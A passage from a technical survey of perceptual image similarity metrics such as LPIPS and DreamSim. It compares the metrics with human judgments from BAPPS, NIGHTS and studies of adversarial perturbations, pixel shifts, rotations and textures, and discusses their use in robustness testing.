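| AlexNet features, all weights equal | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
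| LPIPS with AlexNet | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Human raters | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Random guessing would score 50%. LPIPS scored 6.6 percentage points higher than L2 overall, and 14 points higher on ordinary edits, which include the shifts and warps that pixel distances handle badly. SSIM did no better than L2. LPIPS also scored above the corrected human figure of 67.4%, which is possible because a metric can match the majority's choice more consistently than any one person.

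Most of the gain came from the trained backbone. The weights learned from human choices added 3.3 points on ordinary edits, which were also in the training data, but only 0.3 on real software. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole AlexNet backbone on human choices, its score rose to 77.7% on ordinary edits and fell to 64.3% on real software. Fitting human judgments on one set of distortions can thus make a metric slightly worse on others. This matters for robustness tests because LPIPS was not trained on adversarial perturbations either.

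The averages also hide some reversals. On colourized pictures, LPIPS with a VGG backbone scored 62.5%, below L2 at 63.5%.

For the just-noticeable-difference test, Zhang and colleagues ranked the pairs from smallest to largest distance under each metric and checked how well this ranking put the pairs that people had called "same" first. Among the methods they tried, those that did well on this test usually also did well on the forced-choice test, with a correlation of 0.928 between the two sets of scores.

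### NIGHTS: whole images on which people agree

Fu and colleagues wanted images that differ by more than blur or noise, but less than images of unrelated things do. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets from prompts of the form "An image of a" followed by a category. The images in a triplet show the same kind of thing but can differ in pose, viewpoint, layout, colour or number of objects.

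Over ten rounds of voting, Fu and colleagues removed each triplet as soon as its votes were no longer unanimous. The second round removed about 19% of the original triplets, and the final set has 20,019 triplets with about seven votes each. The researchers also discarded all votes from the roughly 20% of participants who failed at least one attention check.

On the test set, PSNR matched human judgments on 57.1% of triplets. L2 would score the same, since it ranks changes the same way. SSIM scored 57.3%, LPIPS 70.7% and DISTS 86.0%. The concatenated embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP reached 90.8% before any tuning, and DreamSim reached 96.2%.

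These percentages are much higher than the BAPPS scores, partly because of the filtering. When every vote agrees, the majority's pick earns full credit and the formula for the human score gives 100%. A new group of people would probably not reach 100%, because some triplets with real disagreement must have passed the filter. If 80% of people favour one image, seven votes will still be unanimous about 21% of the time. The DreamSim score also doesn't cover the 80% of triplets that Fu and colleagues discarded, many of which presumably involved close calls or competing kinds of similarity.

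Fu and colleagues also ran a just-noticeable-difference test on the NIGHTS test set. Participants saw four images for half a second each, with one-second gaps, and judged whether the first matched the third and the second matched the fourth. They called 20.4% of the altered images identical to the reference. Fu and colleagues scored only the triplets in which participants called exactly one of the two variations identical. They report 411 such triplets in the text but 137 in a comparison table.

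### What a forced choice leaves open

The score depends only on which of two distances is larger, so a high score is not evidence that equal differences in distance look equally large. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 may look much bigger or smaller than the step from 0.2 to 0.3.

The score also does not test whether a metric has a common scale across images, because both distances in a comparison start from the same reference. Suppose metric A gives two distortions of a face distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and gives two distortions of a gravel path the same two values. Metric B gives the same values for the face but 1 and 2 for the gravel. Both metrics rank each pair the same way, so they get the same score. But in a robustness test with a budget of 0.3, all four distorted images are allowed under A and only those of the face under B. If the tester instead averages the smallest distance that fools a network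 on each image, the gravel photographs will dominate the average under B.

Some other experiments compare across references. The just-noticeable-difference ranking in BAPPS pools pairs from many patches, so it tests for a common scale near the limit of visibility. The version in NIGHTS doesn't, because participants again judge only which of two variations of one reference is closer to it. Fu and colleagues compared metrics with average quality ratings in TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted copies of 25 pictures, and found rank correlations of 0.838 for LPIPS, 0.814 for DreamSim and 0.687 for PSNR. If they pooled all the pictures, as is usual, this suggests that LPIPS has a rough common scale for quality, with many exceptions.

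*FoMo* (2026) tests this more directly by asking people which of two image pairs, each with a different reference, is more alike. The images come from a generator that removes noise step by step. Each pair shares its first steps and then splits, and a later split should leave the two images more alike. People's choices followed this order except when the two splitting points were close together. The paper then repeats the test at a larger scale, using established metrics instead of people, and reports over 99.4% agreement once the splitting points are more than 20 steps apart. This is good evidence that the metrics can distinguish large differences from small ones across images, but much weaker evidence about the small distances in most robustness tests.

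A forced choice can't supply a visibility threshold, since people must pick an image even if both look identical to the reference or both look badly damaged. Same-or-different answers could in principle set one at the distance where half of the answers are "same". But Zhang and colleagues reported only how well each metric ranked the pairs, and a threshold from their data would apply to one-second views of small patches. *LipSim* (2023), which presents a metric with guaranteed resistance to small perturbations, used only the forced choices from NIGHTS because the dataset's same-or-different answers were not yet public.

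### Better classifiers are not always better metrics

Zhang and colleagues found that networks whose features were better for classification also tended to match human similarity judgments more closely, with a correlation of 0.640. This would suggest replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a modern classifier.

Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and tested them on BAPPS. They computed distances as in LPIPS, but with all weights equal. Agreement with human judgments rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell. Networks with 20% to 40% accuracy agreed best. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3% accuracy, scored 67.2. A ResNet with only six layers scored 69.1, slightly above AlexNet.

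The same peak appeared when Kumar and colleagues varied a network's depth, its width or the length of its training. Some very shallow ResNets whose training they stopped early scored 70.2, matching the best networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained directly on human choices. The cause remains unclear. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the low-scoring networks were less sensitive to distortions or relied more on fine detail, but neither explained the low scores.

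The drop between ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B5 is only 1.3 points, and all the modern networks still beat L2. BAPPS also tests only low-level distortions. But a larger model also did worse on NIGHTS. Before tuning, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 81.8% in Fu and colleagues' tests, while the smaller ViT-B/32 scored 83.1%. Since ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide among good classifiers, it makes more sense to choose a backbone by its agreement with people.

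Metrics without a deep backbone can also do fairly well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether deep features are necessary and proposes a metric based on linear prediction. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) reports that its hand-designed formula matches human choices on BAPPS better than other low-level metrics do and performs close to deep metrics.

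### Standings in 2025 and 2026

BAPPS is still in use, for example as the benchmark for low-level similarity in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). Researchers no longer all count votes in the same way, so recent scores may not be comparable with older ones. Croce and colleagues treat each triplet as having one correct answer, so a metric that always matches the majority would score 100% instead of about 80%. Their BAPPS scores can't be compared with the old human score of 73.9%.

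They tested CLIP and DINO models after adversarial training, which means further training on adversarial examples so that small perturbations change the output less. The training used ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255 in L∞, and no human similarity judgments. One method, called FARE, trains the model to give a perturbed photograph nearly the same embedding that the original model gave the clean one. These are the results on clean images:

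| Model | NIGHTS | BAPPS (one correct answer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 69.1 |
| The same after FARE | 91.1 | 74.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 65.6 |
| The same after FARE | 87.2 | 73.2 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| The same after FARE | 90.9 | 74.4 |

Adversarial training improved every model on both datasets, which is surprising because it usually makes a network worse on clean images. The robust CLIP models still fall short of DreamSim on NIGHTS, but DreamSim, unlike them, was tuned on that dataset.

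*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for LPIPS and DreamSim. On NIGHTS, DreamSim scored 96.2% and LPIPS 76.4%, higher than the 70.7% that Fu and colleagues had found for LPIPS. On BAPPS, DreamSim scored 68.3% and LPIPS 68.4%. DreamSim therefore matches LPIPS on blur, noise and similar distortions, which it wasn't trained on, and does much better on changes of pose and layout.

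It is less clear that DreamSim's advantage extends to other kinds of similarity. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, assembled UniSim-Bench, which has seven tasks and 25 datasets, to see whether a metric tuned on one task carries over to others. They compared a DreamSim variant with a single backbone to the CLIP model of the same size (ViT-B/32):

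| Task | CLIP | DreamSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the image closer to a reference | 78.0 | 85.7 |
| Pick the image of higher quality | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Judge brightness, contrast and similar attributes | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Find the odd one out of three images | 71.3 | 61.4 |
| Retrieve matching images from a collection | 43.8 | 38.0 |

DreamSim did better on tasks similar to its training task and clearly worse on the last two. Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained their own models on several tasks at once, but these did no better at retrieval. They conclude that perceptual tuning often overfits to the training task.

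However, the correct answers in the odd-one-out test come from category labels, so the result does not quite show a failure to match human perception. A metric could be marked wrong for grouping a brown dog with a brown horse instead of another dog, and some people might make the same choice. Fu and colleagues' own results are stronger evidence, because tuning on NIGHTS also lowered agreement with THINGS, a dataset of human odd-one-out choices among different kinds of objects. DreamSim seems to have become more sensitive to appearance but somewhat less sensitive to category, which may be a good trade for measuring how different a perturbed photograph looks.

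People's judgments of similarity also depend on which aspect of the images they are asked to compare. Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgments of which image in a triplet was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two randomly drawn votes agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. LPIPS matched people's votes only 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, because each gives the same answer whatever the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that takes the question as input, reached 58.4%. A model that Wang and colleagues tuned on these judgments came within 2.8 percentage points of the rate at which people agreed with each other.

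When the question was simply which image looked most different overall, LPIPS rose to 53.9% and DreamSim to 65.1%. *CLPIPS* (2026) retrains LPIPS on people's rankings of generated images, on the grounds that existing metrics still fail to capture judgments specific to a task or a user.

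## Human studies of small and adversarial image changes

BAPPS and NIGHTS contain no adversarial examples, so a metric could match human judgments of blurred patches or generated photographs but not of faint patterns optimized to fool a network. Several groups have therefore shown people perturbed images and asked either whether they noticed a change or what the picture shows.

### Images within a pixel budget that people misname

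Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small pixel distance guarantees that an image still looks the same. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only the network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well. If separate groups give an original and its altered copy different labels, the two cannot look alike.

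They ran one study for each of three distances, including L0, which counts the changed pixels. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers:

| Distance | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Handwritten digits | Under 5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
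| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

For the 3% result, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The attack algorithm changed slightly more pixels without reducing people's accuracy. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so people were mostly reading a different digit rather than guessing. They rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the unaltered digits. If a network also classified the image as the new digit, a robustness test would count that as an error, even though people gave the same answer.

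For the photographs, Sharif and colleagues used SSIM to guide the attack. Both sets of altered images in the L2 study were at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals, but the search for one set started from an image with high SSIM to the original and the search for the other from an image with low SSIM. People named 89% of the first set correctly and 57% of the second, so SSIM captured something about appearance that L2 missed. SSIM is still unreliable for single images. They found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

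These budgets are large by current standards. An L2 distance of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a typical change of about 28/255 per value, and is six times the budget of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues later used on the same dataset. The L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times their budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller budgets. Their results show that a fixed pixel budget can allow an image's content to change, but not that every budget in use does.

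The naming task also misses visible changes that leave the name the same, so measuring visibility requires asking people whether they see a difference.

### How often people notice adversarial perturbations

Laidlaw and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair contained an original photograph and a perturbed copy, and workers answered "same" or "different", as in the BAPPS test. The researchers used seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, giving 21 settings. They report about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs in the paper, or roughly 133 pairs per setting with five judgments per pair, but their conference slides give 21,000 judgments.

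The study also included pairs of identical images, and workers called only 4.1% of these "different". In BAPPS, the corresponding rate was at least 12%, so a "different" answer is better evidence here. These are the percentages of perturbed pairs that workers called "different":

| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ of at most 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| L2 of at most 2.4, 4.7 or 9.4 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
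| Changes to JPEG frequency components | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| Small spatial warps (StAdv) | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| Colour shifts (ReColorAdv) | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| LPIPS of at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1, first search method (PPGD) | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPIPS of at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1, second search method (LPA) | 14 | 27 | 45 |

Changes within the usual ImageNet budgets were fairly hard to notice. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, people called 11% of pairs "different", not far above the false-alarm rate. The usual L2 budget of 3.0 lies between two settings with rates of 8% and 12%. Doubling the L∞ budget to 8/255 raised the rate to 39%.

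Laidlaw and colleagues correlated each metric's average distance in each setting with the percentage of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 for their unweighted LPIPS with an AlexNet backbone and 0.88 for L2. An ordinary AlexNet matched people's judgments better than the other backbones they tried.

An earlier version of the paper describes a larger study with a different task. Participants saw both images for two seconds and picked the one they thought was the original, so they would be right about 50% of the time if the perturbation were invisible. The study covered 14 kinds of attack and about 37,000 judgments. AlexNet again did best, but its correlation was lower, at 0.84, which could be due to the wider range of attacks or the change of task.

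The gap between 0.94 for LPIPS and 0.88 for L2 is modest for a comparison of 21 points. If the settings were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and from 0.72 to 0.95 for L2. The uncertainty is probably larger, because three settings of the same attack are not independent. LPIPS may still have a real advantage despite the overlap between the intervals, since both metrics were computed on the same images.

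L2's strong performance is more surprising, given how badly it handles shifts and blur. The study's design probably explains part of this. Making an attack stronger increases almost any distance measure and makes the change easier to see, so even a crude metric will get much of the ordering right.

Detection rates also depend on the task. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether individual images were perturbed. They first saw an example of a clean image and one with a perturbation of 8/255. Each set of 50 images contained ten photographs, each in a clean version and with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right on 80% of the images, so overall accuracy is not very informative unless the answers on clean images are counted separately.

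### Why good averages allow large errors on single images

The correlation of 0.94 measures how well LPIPS predicts the average visibility of a setting, but a robustness test uses the metric on one image at a time.

Suppose a setting has ten images, all with an LPIPS of 0.3. Nobody notices the change in nine of them, and everybody notices it in the tenth. The average visibility is 10%. If that is typical for an LPIPS of 0.3, the setting fits the overall trend perfectly, even though the obvious change has the same LPIPS distance as the nine invisible ones.

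A simple model shows how far the two correlations can diverge. Let B be the variance between settings and W the variance among images within a setting, and scale LPIPS and visibility so that B and W are the same for both. Suppose that LPIPS tracks the differences between settings perfectly but has no relation to visibility within a setting. The correlation over single images is then:

r(single images) = B / (B + W)

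Averaging over n images divides the variance within a setting by n, so the correlation over averages is:

r(averages) = B / (B + W/n)

With 133 images per setting, this gives:

| Standard deviation within a setting | Correlation over averages | Correlation over single images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as between settings | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Twice that between settings | 0.97 | 0.20 |

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much variation the averages leave out. About 25% of all answers were "different". If each "different" answer counts as 1 and each "same" answer as 0, and every setting has the same number of answers, the total variance is 0.187. The variance between the 21 settings is 0.036, or 19% of the total. A metric that predicted every setting's average exactly, but none of the variation within settings, would have a correlation of only √0.19, or about 0.44, with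 individual answers.

The other 81% includes guesses and differences between viewers, which no image metric could predict. Some of it presumably comes from differences between images, which is the part that matters for a robustness test. The correlation over averages doesn't show how much of that part LPIPS captures.

When the two attacks with LPIPS budgets had a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of pairs "different" for one search method and 27% for the other. A standard correction for false alarms, (p − 0.041)/(1 − 0.041), lowers these to about 5% and 24%. The first method may have produced smaller distances on average, since the limit is only a maximum. Still, "LPIPS of at most 0.5" clearly does not correspond to one level of visibility.

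These figures also give little support to the later use of 0.5 as the point where people start to see a difference. Some people noticed changes at a limit of 0.25, and most answers were still "same" at a limit of 1.

### Testing the changes that a model ranks as most and least visible

An attack with a perceptual budget searches for changes that are more visible to people than the metric predicts, and a fixed set of distorted images may contain few of them. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) used each model to generate its own test images. For a given photograph, they computed the two changes of equal L2 size to which the model was most and least sensitive. These are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, where J is the Jacobian of the model's response to the photograph.

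If the model resembles human vision, people should detect the first change when it is very faint and the second only when it is strong. The predicted detection threshold is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the change's eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 10,000 and 1, for example, the second change would have to be 100 times as strong as the first for people to detect it.

Berardino and colleagues measured the thresholds on six photographs. On each trial, a viewer saw the original and a distorted copy for one second each, with a half-second blank screen between them, and picked the more distorted one. They varied the strength of the change over 120 trials and took the threshold to be the strength at which the viewer was right 75% of the time. The model's score was the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds, averaged over photographs and viewers. A score of 0 means people found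 both changes equally easy to see, and a score of 2 means the supposedly less visible change had to be about 7.4 times as strong for people to see it equally well.

Berardino and colleagues first tested six layers of the classifier VGG16 with ten viewers. The early layers predicted human sensitivity moderately well, and the deeper ones did worse. People found the change that a layer predicted would be hardest to see easier to detect when the prediction came from a deeper layer. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to ignore too much, or that its architecture discards information. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels.

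LPIPS gives a change a small total distance only if the change is small in every layer, ignoring channels whose weight is zero. This is one reason to expect it to do better than a single deep layer.

The second experiment compared models fitted to human ratings of distorted images. One was a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and another was a weighted combination of 13 VGG16 layers. The third was a model of early vision with only 12 parameters, based on the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. This model compares each small area of the image with its surroundings, then adjusts the result for local brightness and contrast, a step called gain control.

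All three models predicted ratings of new distorted images about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 for the four-layer network, 0.84 for the weighted VGG16 and 0.82 for the early-vision model. But in the eigenvector test, with 19 viewers, the early-vision model did much better than both networks. The networks did somewhat worse than even the early layers of the original VGG16, which had not been fitted to human ratings.

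A simplified early-vision model with one stage of gain control had a correlation of only 0.74 with the ratings, but it also did better than both networks on the eigenvector test. Choosing a model by its agreement with the ratings would therefore have led to one that was worse at predicting which changes people can see.

The weighted VGG16 closely resembles LPIPS, which appeared a year later, but it has one weight per layer instead of one per channel and does not normalize the feature vectors. The experiment is therefore not a direct test of LPIPS, but it gives good reason to doubt that high BAPPS scores guarantee the right sensitivity to changes chosen by an optimizer. With only six photographs and two changes per model for each, the test is also more informative about extreme cases than about typical perturbations.

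Because visibility depends on the direction of a change, a threshold measured with one kind of pattern may not apply to another of the same size. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a brain-imaging study, limited most of its analyses to perturbations of size 5 after a pilot experiment found that this size was below the threshold at which people detect noise. The pilot reasonably supports calling the perturbations invisible if it used the same kinds of patterns as the main experiment.

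### Perturbations that influence people's answers

People can notice a perturbation or change their answer because of it, and either can happen without the other. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) studied perturbations that people could see but that would not change their answers if they had unlimited time.

Each perturbation was optimized to fool ten networks at once, since perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. Each network had an extra input layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

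Thirty-eight people then classified each image as one of two categories, such as cat or dog. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each to interrupt further processing of the image. The short exposure keeps people from getting every clean image right, which makes small effects easier to measure.

A drop in accuracy could simply mean that the perturbation had made the picture harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues used two further conditions to deal with this:

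- They flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This leaves its overall statistics almost unchanged but disrupts its relation to the picture.
- They showed an object from neither category, such as an aeroplane in a session about cats and dogs, with a perturbation of 40/255 towards one of the two. Every answer is wrong here, so any preference for the perturbation's target cannot come from a loss of accuracy.

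In one study, adversarial examples that transferred strongly between networks also influenced people's choices. This is evidence that the perturbations contain features that human vision responds to. It does not mean that people would mistake a perturbed image of a cat for a dog under normal viewing conditions.

The size of such an effect also needs careful interpretation, because some answers are guesses. Suppose viewers recognize 90% of the clean images and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 95%. A perturbation that made every guess wrong, without affecting the recognized images, would lower accuracy to 90%. With the aeroplane, viewers have no correct option, so even a weak influence can shift many answers.

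*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" option to its tests of perturbed digits and CIFAR-10 images to reduce guessing. It uses images with random noise as a control and never shows the same person two perturbed versions of one image. The extra option matters most when accuracy is low. In Sharif and colleagues' L∞ study, people named 36% of the most misleading images correctly, but they recognized only about 29% if they guessed evenly among the ten labels whenever they failed to recognize an object.

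In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that perturbations designed to fool networks also affect human judgments, even when they are less conspicuous than those in the earlier study. The team included Elsayed and several other researchers from that study. They note that a person might dismiss such a perturbation as a harmless imaging artefact. A viewer who does so could still be influenced by it.

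*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a stronger effect. The study generated perturbations with a small pixel distance from ordinary networks and from "robustified" networks, which are trained to resist perturbations. Only the perturbations from robustified networks strongly changed which category people reported, and they could direct people to a chosen category. The paper uses the term "wormholes" for these small pixel changes that lead from one category to a very different one.

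The paper treats its results as a lower bound on how easily small changes can alter human perception, because the networks are imperfect models of human vision and may miss other wormholes. It leaves open whether every image has a wormhole nearby and whether wormholes lead to every category.

This result undermines a common assumption in robustness tests, that an image's correct label stays the same under any pixel change within a small budget. If a perturbation leads both people and a network to identify a different object, the network's changed answer does not show that it is less robust than human vision. Laidlaw and colleagues generated each perturbation against a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack, so their visibility figures may not hold for perturbations made against ordinary networks.

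People also differ in where they draw the line between categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to create images that lie between two categories, then tried to steer individual participants towards one of them. With natural images, steering worked best for pairs such as bird and monkey, or frog and turtle. Participants took longer to answer when an image was more ambiguous. Tuning a network on the group's choices improved its predictions by about 4%, and tuning on an individual's choices by about 2%. These images are ambiguous by design, so the results may not apply to slightly altered photographs of clear objects. But near a category boundary, people can classify the same image differently, and a single perceptual distance cannot represent that disagreement.

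## Controlled tests that make the metrics fail

Researchers can also test a metric on images for which the right answer is fairly clear in advance. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel should score as close to the original. Two patches of the same lawn should score as more alike than a patch of lawn and a synthetic copy of it, and adding a pattern too faint to see should not change which of two images scores as closer to a third. Learned metrics often fail such tests, sometimes more often than plain pixel distances do.

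### Shifts of a few pixels

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first measured how well people notice small shifts. Thirty participants saw pairs of 256 × 256 pixel crops side by side, with one crop taken up to nine pixels away from the other, and judged whether the two were the same. Each size of shift received 150 answers:

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
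| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered "same" (%) | 93 | 81 | 56 | 35 | 27 | 10 |

After the standard correction for false alarms, people noticed about 14% of the one-pixel shifts and 40% of the two-pixel shifts. A one-pixel shift is therefore hard to see but not invisible, at least for people who know that shifts may occur. Ghildyal and Liu told participants about the shifts because people in a pilot study did not know what kind of difference to look for.

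They then moved both distorted images in each BAPPS triplet by a few pixels, left the reference where it was, and counted how often a metric changed its choice. They used BAPPS images at 256 × 256 pixels and copies shrunk to the usual 64 × 64. These are the percentages of triplets on which the choice flipped:

| Metric | 64 × 64, 1 pixel | 64 × 64, 3 pixels | 256 × 256, 1 pixel | 256 × 256, 3 pixels |
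| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 12.3 | 28.8 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| SSIM | 13.1 | 32.7 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| DISTS | 5.6 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 6.8 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| PIM | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 3.5 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

PIM is a metric learned without human similarity judgments from neighbouring video frames, which often differ by small shifts. A low flip rate alone doesn't prove that a metric is good, because a formula that always picked the brighter image would hardly ever flip.

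Shifts harm LPIPS less when it is judged by its agreement with people, which is a more direct measure. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), which introduced PIM, shifted the BAPPS reference patches. A three-pixel shift lowered the forced-choice score of LPIPS by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 11 for a multi-scale version of SSIM. But on the same-or-different judgments, a two-pixel shift lowered the LPIPS score by about 3 points with its learned weights and 7 with equal weights. In a forced choice, the shift adds to both distances, so much of the effect probably cancels. The same-or-different score pools many patches, and a shift adds more distance to some than to others.

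LPIPS is sensitive to shifts partly because its backbone skips positions. AlexNet's first layer computes features only at every fourth pixel (a stride of 4), and later layers skip positions too. Suppose a row of fine detail has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, .... A layer that keeps every second value gets 1, 1, 1 from this row but 0, 0, 0 after a one-pixel shift, an effect called aliasing. If the layer first replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours (weights ¼, ½, ¼), every value becomes 0.5 and the shift has no effect.

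Ghildyal and Liu added this kind of blurring to AlexNet and reduced the first stride from 4 to 1. The flip rate for one-pixel shifts of full-size images was 0.57%, compared with 2.87% for an ordinary LPIPS that they retrained in the same way. Agreement with people was only slightly lower, at 70.48% compared with 70.65%. However, the blur in the example above also makes the stripes identical to plain grey, so a metric that blurred too heavily would assign almost no distance to fine perturbations.

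### Rotation, scaling and changes of light

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, compared metrics with human detection thresholds. A metric has no threshold of its own, since almost any change produces some distance above zero. They therefore constructed one in three steps:

1. Use human quality ratings from TID2013 to convert each metric's distances to a common scale from 0 to 1.
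2. Find the point on this scale at which people pick the distorted image over the original 75% of the time. With five observers and 1,500 choices, this was 0.44.
3. Rotate, shift or enlarge photographs until the metric's average converted distance reaches 0.44.

If a metric resembles human vision, the size of the change in the last step should match the size at which people start to notice that change. These are the results for ImageNet photographs, with shifts measured in degrees of visual angle:

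| Change | People | Pixel distance | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS | PIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | 0.23° | 0.04° | 0.03° | 0.05° | 0.13° | 0.15° |
| Rotation | 3.6° | 0.19° | 0.15° | 0.15° | 0.11° | 0.2° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

By this measure, a rotation of 0.15° counts as visible under LPIPS, although people notice a rotation only when it is about 24 times as large. For shifts, DISTS and PIM are close enough to human perception that the difference could be measurement error. No metric matched people on every transformation.

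The mismatch also varies between image sets, so multiplying the distances by a constant would not fix it. On small images of handwritten digits, the LPIPS threshold for rotation was 3.7°, almost the same as the human threshold. On the TID2013 photographs, LPIPS was less sensitive to enlargement than people are, with a threshold of 5.7%.

Metrics can fail on colour changes too. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also ranked the transformations by the smallest pixel difference that made each one noticeable. On ImageNet photographs, people were more sensitive to scaling, shifts and rotation than to changes in the colour of the light. LPIPS was most sensitive to a yellow-blue change in the light and least sensitive to scaling.

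The exact numbers depend on the conversion through TID2013, which contains mostly noise, compression and similar damage. A threshold of 0.44 is surprisingly high, since it means people often miss changes almost halfway up the rating scale. But a lower threshold would make the metrics look even more sensitive to rotation, so an overestimate would not explain the mismatch.

The human thresholds depend on the task too. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues cite an older shift threshold of 0.024° for simple synthetic patterns, about a tenth of their own figure for photographs. Ghildyal and Liu's participants noticed many two-pixel shifts, but they saw square crops side by side and could compare their edges.

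*RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024) removed that cue by showing round, soft-edged images that did not line up on the screen. The images were 454 pixels wide and covered about 7.1° of the visual field, so a shift of 0.23° would be about 15 pixels.

RAID also measures how large a change looks once people can see it. It covers 24 photographs with nine levels each of rotation, shift, scaling and noise, or 864 distorted images. On each trial, an observer saw two pairs of images and picked the pair with the larger difference. Daudén-Oliver and colleagues used more than 20,000 choices by 105 observers to assign a number to each distortion level, so that the gaps between numbers best predicted the choices.

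For one photograph, a rotation of 2° scored 0.55 and a rotation of 18° scored 4.92, almost nine times as much. The apparent size of a distortion generally grew roughly linearly for rotation, shifts and scaling, but levelled off for noise. Rotation was more noticeable in photographs with a marked horizon, and noise in those with flat regions. A metric with a common scale across images and distortions should reproduce all these patterns, which is a much harder test than ranking two distortions of one patch.

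### Two crops of one texture

In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) tested metrics on textures while evaluating a new method for synthesizing textures. They cut 10,000 random crops from large photographs of each of nine textures, including grass, pebbles and cloth. They also made 10,000 imitations of each texture with each of three methods, one older and two of their own. A good metric should usually rate two real crops as more similar than a real crop and an imitation.

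The table shows how often the average distances were in that order. The last two columns compare the distance between two real crops with the distance to the closest kind of imitation.

| Metric | Textures with real crops closest | Correct comparisons out of 27 | Grass: real, imitation | Pebbles: real, imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamSim | 7 of 9 | 25 | 0.198, 0.268 | 0.176, 0.224 |
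| DISTS | 4 of 9 | 19, with 2 ties | 0.273, 0.271 | 0.245, 0.268 |
| LPIPS | 0 of 9 | 7, with 1 tie | 0.288, 0.272 | 0.436, 0.429 |

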